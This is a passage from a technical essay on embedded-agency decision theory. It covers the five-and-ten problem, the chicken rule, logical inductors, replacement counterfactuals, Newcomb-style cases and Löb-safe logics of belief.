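The second obstacle in Garrabrant's title remains even with a powerful predictor. A coin flip determines which of two situations the agent is in, and the agent sees the result before it acts. On tails, it gets the bill it takes. On heads, it gets the bill plus 100 dollars times the probability that it would have taken the five on tails. The best plan is to take the five on tails and the ten on heads, which pays 5 and 110 dollars, or 57.50 on average. The exploring agent instead learns to take the ten in both cases, because exploring the five on tails costs it 5 dollars and nothing it does on heads affects what it would have done on tails. It earns little more than 10 dollars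 on average. An updateless agent would choose the plan before seeing the coin, but Garrabrant knew of no way to give a logical inductor a fixed set of earlier beliefs on which to base that choice.

### Is the first obstacle only an approximation error?

Slepnev replied that agents that have an oracle or are defined in provability logic don't need the chicken rule, as modal UDT had shown. He concluded that the first obstacle comes from the approximation, not from what it approximates.

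Eisenstat partly agreed. One can require an inductor to respect the laws of propositional logic and to give probability 1 to everything already proved. The sentence "if A = 10 then U = 10" has a short proof from the universe's code. Once the inductor has that proof, it gives probability 0 to the agent taking the ten and getting a payoff other than 10. As long as taking the ten has positive probability, the expected payoff conditional on taking it is exactly 10, and no trader can push that value to 0. Eisenstat said inductors of this kind solve the five-and-ten problem in Garrabrant's post.

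But he added that Garrabrant's example was only an illustration. The intended problems are ones where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to, and must generalise from experience. If a long computation determines what the ten pays, for instance, the agent may have to decide before it can find a proof. It then has only the record of earlier days, and a trader can again distort the estimate for an action missing from that record. Eisenstat thought this was a different kind of problem from the one modal UDT solves, and would need new ideas.

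### Recent work on agents that predict their own actions

Two papers from 2025 study variants of AIXI that treat their own actions as part of the world they predict. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines one that uses a single distribution for both its actions and its observations. In the paper's simplest environment, the payoff is whichever number the agent returns, 0 or 1, much like the five-and-ten universe. Even there, an adversary can choose a sequence of actions for which the agent never becomes reliably certain that the payoff will match the action. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes this failure in deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce such a sequence. Their result concerns actions the agent does take, so the difficulty is separate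 from Garrabrant's.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) deals directly with actions of probability zero. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, and rate actions by conditional expected payoff. To avoid dividing by zero, the paper assumes a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible history a positive probability. An agent can satisfy this assumption without exploring by including among its hypotheses a universe in which everything happens at random.

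This assumption makes the conditional payoffs well defined, but they can still be wrong. Suppose the agent considers just two universes. In one, it always takes the five and gets 5. In the other, it chooses at random each day. The five then pays 5 with probability 0.98, and 0 or 10 with probability 0.01 each, while the ten pays 0 with probability 0.98, and 5 or 10 with probability 0.01 each. Taking the ten is possible only in the random universe, so the agent expects 0.01 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.15 dollars from it, and takes the five. Even if the ten would really have paid 10, the agent never finds out. Everything the agent sees matches the universe where it always takes the five, so its predictions about what will actually happen keep improving while its estimate for the ten stays at 15 cents.

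## Proposals that do without the rule

The chicken rule and exploration both stop an agent from being certain that it won't take an action. *5-and-10* notes that whether an algorithm has the problem depends on what it is allowed to deduce about itself. Two kinds of proposal try to solve the problem without making the agent unpredictable to itself. One has the agent ask instead what a different program would earn, and the other changes the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer applies to the agent's reasoning.

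### What a different program would earn

JoshuaOSHickman's *A rephrasing of and footnote to an embedded agency proposal* (LessWrong, March 2022) explains a construction first posted in December 2021, using the example of a sensible professor who wonders whether to slash the tires of his own car. If he did it, he would surely have an excellent reason, so learning that he had done it would suggest that it was wise. Instead of reasoning this way, the professor imagines a person just like himself who has simply slashed the tires, and sees that this person can't drive to work.

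The construction takes the agent out of the conditional. *Exploring decision theories with counterfactuals*, a follow-up by the same author, repeats the code. In a simplified form, the universe takes a program X as input, and the agent asks about two programs that always return the same number:

```
U(X):
    if X() = 10: return 10
    if X() = 5:  return 5

Five(): return 5
Ten():  return 10

A():
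    spend some time looking for proofs of sentences of the form
      "U(Five) = x and U(Ten) = y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    return 5 if one of the proofs has x > y, and 10 if none has
```

(In the original, the replacement program returns a fixed choice in the present situation and behaves like the agent in all others. With only one situation, this makes no difference.)

The agent still follows the odd rule that misled the agent in *Embedded Agency*, taking the ten only if it finds no proof in favour of the five. The earlier derivation needed two facts: a proof of the spurious sentence P makes the agent take the five, and taking the five makes P true. The corresponding sentence here, P′, is "U(Five) = 5 and U(Ten) = 0". A proof of P′ would still make the agent take the five, but taking the five wouldn't make P′ true, because the program Ten returns 10 whatever A does.

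PA can prove the result of running Ten, and this refutes P′. In PA, the sentence □P′ → P′ is therefore equivalent to "P′ has no proof", which PA can't prove if it is consistent, so the premise of Löb's theorem isn't met. PA also refutes the other two sentences with x > y. If PA is consistent, the agent therefore takes the ten, however long it searches.

This agent can safely know what it will do. With a limited search, it is an ordinary program, so PA proves A = 10 and therefore "if A = 5 then U(A) = 0". The agent never searches for a proof of that conditional. Benson-Tilsen's complaint that the chicken rule sabotages self-knowledge doesn't apply to this agent.

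Replacement also helps on the version of Troll Bridge where the explosion depends on whether PA is consistent. PA does not prove what payoff a program that always crosses would get, so the agent has no reason to be certain of an explosion. An agent that thought PA very likely to be consistent would cross.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* similarly proposed an agent that numbers its decisions. For each action, the agent considers a copy of itself that takes that action at the decision with the current number, and chooses the action whose copy provably does best. One commenter replied that this seems to solve the problem by reintroducing a Cartesian barrier, a clean separation between the decision process and everything else. Another asked how an agent embedded in its environment in some complicated way could work out what a different agent would earn in its position.

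As these comments point out, the method assumes U(X), which is in effect a function from actions to payoffs. Textbook decision theory takes this function for granted, but an agent inside its universe was supposed to lack it. The function is easy to write down in the five-and-ten universe because the agent appears there only to make its choice. A comment under *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* says that spurious counterfactuals arise only from using the logical "if" in place of a counterfactual one, and that a formalism without this specific bug isn't very hard to invent. If that is right, the five-and-ten problem is a weak test of such a formalism, and we need a harder test.

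### Whether this is causal decision theory

A commenter agreed that JoshuaOSHickman's first version works on the five-and-ten problem, but called it basically causal decision theory. The commenter doubted that it would handle other problems that proof-based UDT was meant to solve, such as the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver makes the same decision at two exits that he can't tell apart.

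The comparison is with the *do* operator, which represents an intervention in a causal model. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes the procedure as deleting the equation that determines a variable and replacing that variable with a fixed value in all the other equations. Replacing A with Ten likewise removes whatever produced the agent's choice and keeps the rest of the universe. JoshuaOSHickman accepts the comparison and presents the first version as the causal case.

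Newcomb's problem shows when this matters. Suppose that the predictor has its own copy of the agent, and that we replace only the program that makes the choice:

```
U(X):
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() = 1, else 0
    return box2 if X() = 1, else box1 + box2
```

Let One be the program that always takes only the second box, and Two the program that always takes both. Whatever A does, U(Two) is 1,000 more than U(One). The agent therefore never finds a proof in favour of taking one box. If its default is to take both boxes, it takes both and gets 1,000.

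Making one box the default doesn't help, because the Löbian argument still applies. Suppose A takes one box unless it finds a proof that Two earns more. Let Q be the sentence "U(One) = 0 and U(Two) = 1,000", which is true exactly when A takes both boxes. A proof of Q would make A take both boxes, which would make Q true. PA therefore proves □Q → Q, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q. A then takes both boxes and gets 1,000. Replacement blocked this argument in the five-and-ten problem only because it left no run of A in the universe.

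If we write X() in the predictor's line as well, U(One) is 1,000,000 and U(Two) is 1,000, and the agent takes one box. But the method has no rule that requires this. Whoever writes U(X) has to know that the predictor is running the agent, which is the same difficulty Nesov found when he considered substituting an equivalent program.

Taking both boxes is a flaw to anyone who wanted the agent to recognise its own copies, but not to the many decision theorists who would take both boxes anyway.

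### Precommitments and older copies

In a follow-up, JoshuaOSHickman tries to get beyond causal decision theory by letting the agent return a new version of itself along with its choice. The universe uses the new version from then on. In a game with ten rounds of five-or-ten, for example, an agent could consider every plan for all ten rounds. To imitate UDT, the agent ignores its current situation, commits to a choice for every situation it could face, and then runs the resulting program on its actual situation.

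The follow-up also compares the construction to functional decision theory. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes that theory as choosing what one's decision function should output, knowing that the same function may be in use elsewhere. The follow-up finds the theory's central formula nearly identical to its own counterfactuals, provided that "all self-pointers are used correctly", which requires solving the problem of finding the function's copies.

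A precommitment helps only where the universe uses the new version of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a causal agent that will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. If the agent can change its code before it is copied, it makes itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2. If it can change its code only afterwards, it does not, because it treats the other copy's decision as independent of its own, and both defect and get 1.

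They also describe a blackmailer who has the agent's original source code. The blackmailer can release a computer virus that costs each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but will do so only if confident that the agent will pay. After the blackmailer obtains the code, but before the decision to release the virus, the agent can modify itself to refuse. A causal agent doesn't, because changing its current code doesn't change the blackmailer's copy. If it is certain that the copy won't adopt the change, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being changed, since it expects the blackmail to happen in any case and would lose $50 million more by refusing than by paying. An agent that saw its decision and the copy's decision as one would adopt the change, and the blackmailer wouldn't release the virus.

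### Why the copies are hard to find

We could handle cases like these by intervening on the output of the agent's algorithm instead of on its physical action. Soares and Fallenstein compare two ways of doing this in their shorter paper. They use "counterpossible" there to mean a counterfactual whose antecedent is logically impossible.

The first way uses a logical graph. In the causal graph of the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, the two players' actions are separate nodes, so setting one does not change the other. The logical graph adds a node for the algorithm both players run, with arrows to both actions. Setting that node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, for a payoff of 2, and setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for a payoff of 1.

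However, a description of the physical world doesn't include a node for each algorithm, so someone has to construct this graph. That requires a way to tell that two machines implement the same algorithm, even if one program is written in a different programming language or deliberately obfuscated.

Finding all the exact copies wouldn't be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time, and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs from the first section, cooperating still earns more on average (1.6 against 1.4). A method that recognised only exact copies would treat this opponent's action as fixed and defect. The correct graph needs a second node for the random element. An agent that acts on a rough model of the first one, without containing its code, is even harder to handle, because nobody has defined how changing one logical fact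 affects another.

The second way is the proof search that modal UDT and its relatives use. It needs no graph or list of copies, because the search finds the copies in the course of proving what follows from A = a.

Without the chicken rule, the agent risks spurious counterfactuals about actions it doesn't take. Replacing the agent A with Ten, a program that returns 10, avoids false antecedents because Ten really does return 10. But Ten has no logical connection to the copies of A elsewhere in the universe, so we have to find those copies ourselves to restore the connections. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that a satisfactory general method for this exists.

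Meulemans and colleagues try to keep the connections in a different way. Their agents have beliefs about how the other agents and the environment depend on them, rather than assuming that everything else stays the same when they deviate from their policies. When an agent considers an action it never takes, it infers that it would be in a different universe if it took that action. If it expects the other player to defect too in that universe, defecting no longer looks attractive, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Nobody has to mark the copies, but what the agent expects from untaken actions now depends on its initial beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong, as they were for the agent that valued the ten at 15 cents.

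### Opponents that notice the replacement

Even if we replace every copy, another agent may treat the replacement differently from the original. JoshuaOSHickman gives the example of an opponent that cooperates only if its cooperation gets the other player to cooperate. It can't influence a program that always cooperates or one that always defects, so it defects against both. An agent that evaluates its options by replacement therefore expects defection either way and defects, even though the opponent might have cooperated with the agent itself. FairBot doesn't cause this problem, since it cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

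To fix this, the author adds the assumption that agents that read each other's code shouldn't distinguish between choices committed to in advance and choices reached by deliberating. The argument is that an agent that exploits unconditional cooperators gives everyone a reason not to send it an unconditional cooperator. But the remedy depends on other agents behaving this way, and the author concedes that a powerful predictor might not.

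### Logics without Löb's theorem

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, changes the logic of belief instead of the question. In his logics the box means "the agent believes" or "the agent knows" instead of "PA proves". The ingredients of Löb's theorem are then principles about the agent's mind:

| Ingredient of Löb's proof | As a principle about belief | Ahrenbach's choice |
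|---|---|---|
| If P is a theorem, so is □P | The agent believes every theorem | Keeps it |
| □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q) | The agent believes what follows from its beliefs | Keeps it |
| □P → □□P | If the agent believes P, it believes that it believes P | Gives it up |
| Self-referential sentences | The agent can think about sentences that mention its own beliefs | Wants to keep them |

The third principle is called positive introspection. Löb's proof uses it at line 4 to get from □B to □□B. Without that line, the proof can't establish □B → □P.

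Ahrenbach gives it up because the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if Löb's theorem applies to them. A logic of belief normally includes the principle that the agent doesn't believe contradictions, or □⊥ → ⊥. The agent believes every theorem, so it believes this one, and Löb's theorem then implies that it believes ⊥. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) describes a related danger for a policy that certifies claims. If the policy meets the conditions for Löb's theorem and concludes that its accepting a claim would make the claim correct, it will accept the claim.

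Ahrenbach's logics drop positive introspection, so an agent may believe that it is raining without believing that it believes this. They also drop the principle that an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't know it, because for knowledge this principle would bring positive introspection back. He replaces these principles with weaker links between belief and knowledge. In the stronger of his two logics, an agent that believes P doesn't believe that it fails to know P. In the weaker one, it doesn't know that it fails to know P.

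Giving up positive introspection isn't enough if the agent can really form self-referential sentences. Both logics say that whatever the agent knows is true and that it knows every theorem. Write KP for "the agent knows P", and let G be a sentence equivalent to ¬KG, "the agent doesn't know this sentence". Then:

1. If KG, then G is true, so ¬KG. Therefore ¬KG.
2. G, from line 1 and the choice of G.
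3. KG, because line 2 makes G a theorem. This contradicts line 1.

Logicians call this argument the knower paradox. It uses neither Löb's theorem nor positive introspection. Ahrenbach proves his logics safe by giving a small model in which positive introspection fails, but no model of these logics can contain a sentence like G. The argument doesn't affect the belief operator on its own, because beliefs don't have to be true.

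The paper doesn't discuss the five-and-ten problem, so we have to apply its logic of belief ourselves. Suppose the agent from *Embedded Agency* takes the five if it believes the spurious sentence P, and the ten otherwise. Since P is true exactly when the agent takes the five, P is equivalent to □P. In provability logic, it follows that P is true. Without Löb's theorem, either the agent believes P, takes the five and is right, or it doesn't believe P, takes the ten, and P is false. Ahrenbach's principles about belief allow both cases, so they make it possible for the agent to take the ten but don't ensure it.

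Spurious counterfactuals also remain possible. If an agent works out that it will take the ten, it believes A ≠ 5, and the two principles that Ahrenbach keeps then make it believe every conditional that assigns a payoff to taking the five. An agent that compares such conditionals would still need the chicken rule or some other safeguard.

An agent that searches for proofs in PA can't adopt the proposal, because PA proves □P → □□P. Making proofs harder to check doesn't easily get rid of Löb's theorem either. Critch's bounded version assumed that the effort needed to verify a proof is proportional to the proof's length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) allows that effort to grow polynomially with the length and still obtains the bounded theorem.

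That paper uses the theorem to show that DupocBot, a program much like the bounded FairBot, cooperates with its copy. Without the theorem, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both remain possible, just as taking the five and taking the ten did. Ahrenbach mentions the cooperation results by Barasz and colleagues and by Critch, and leaves open whether agents using his logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
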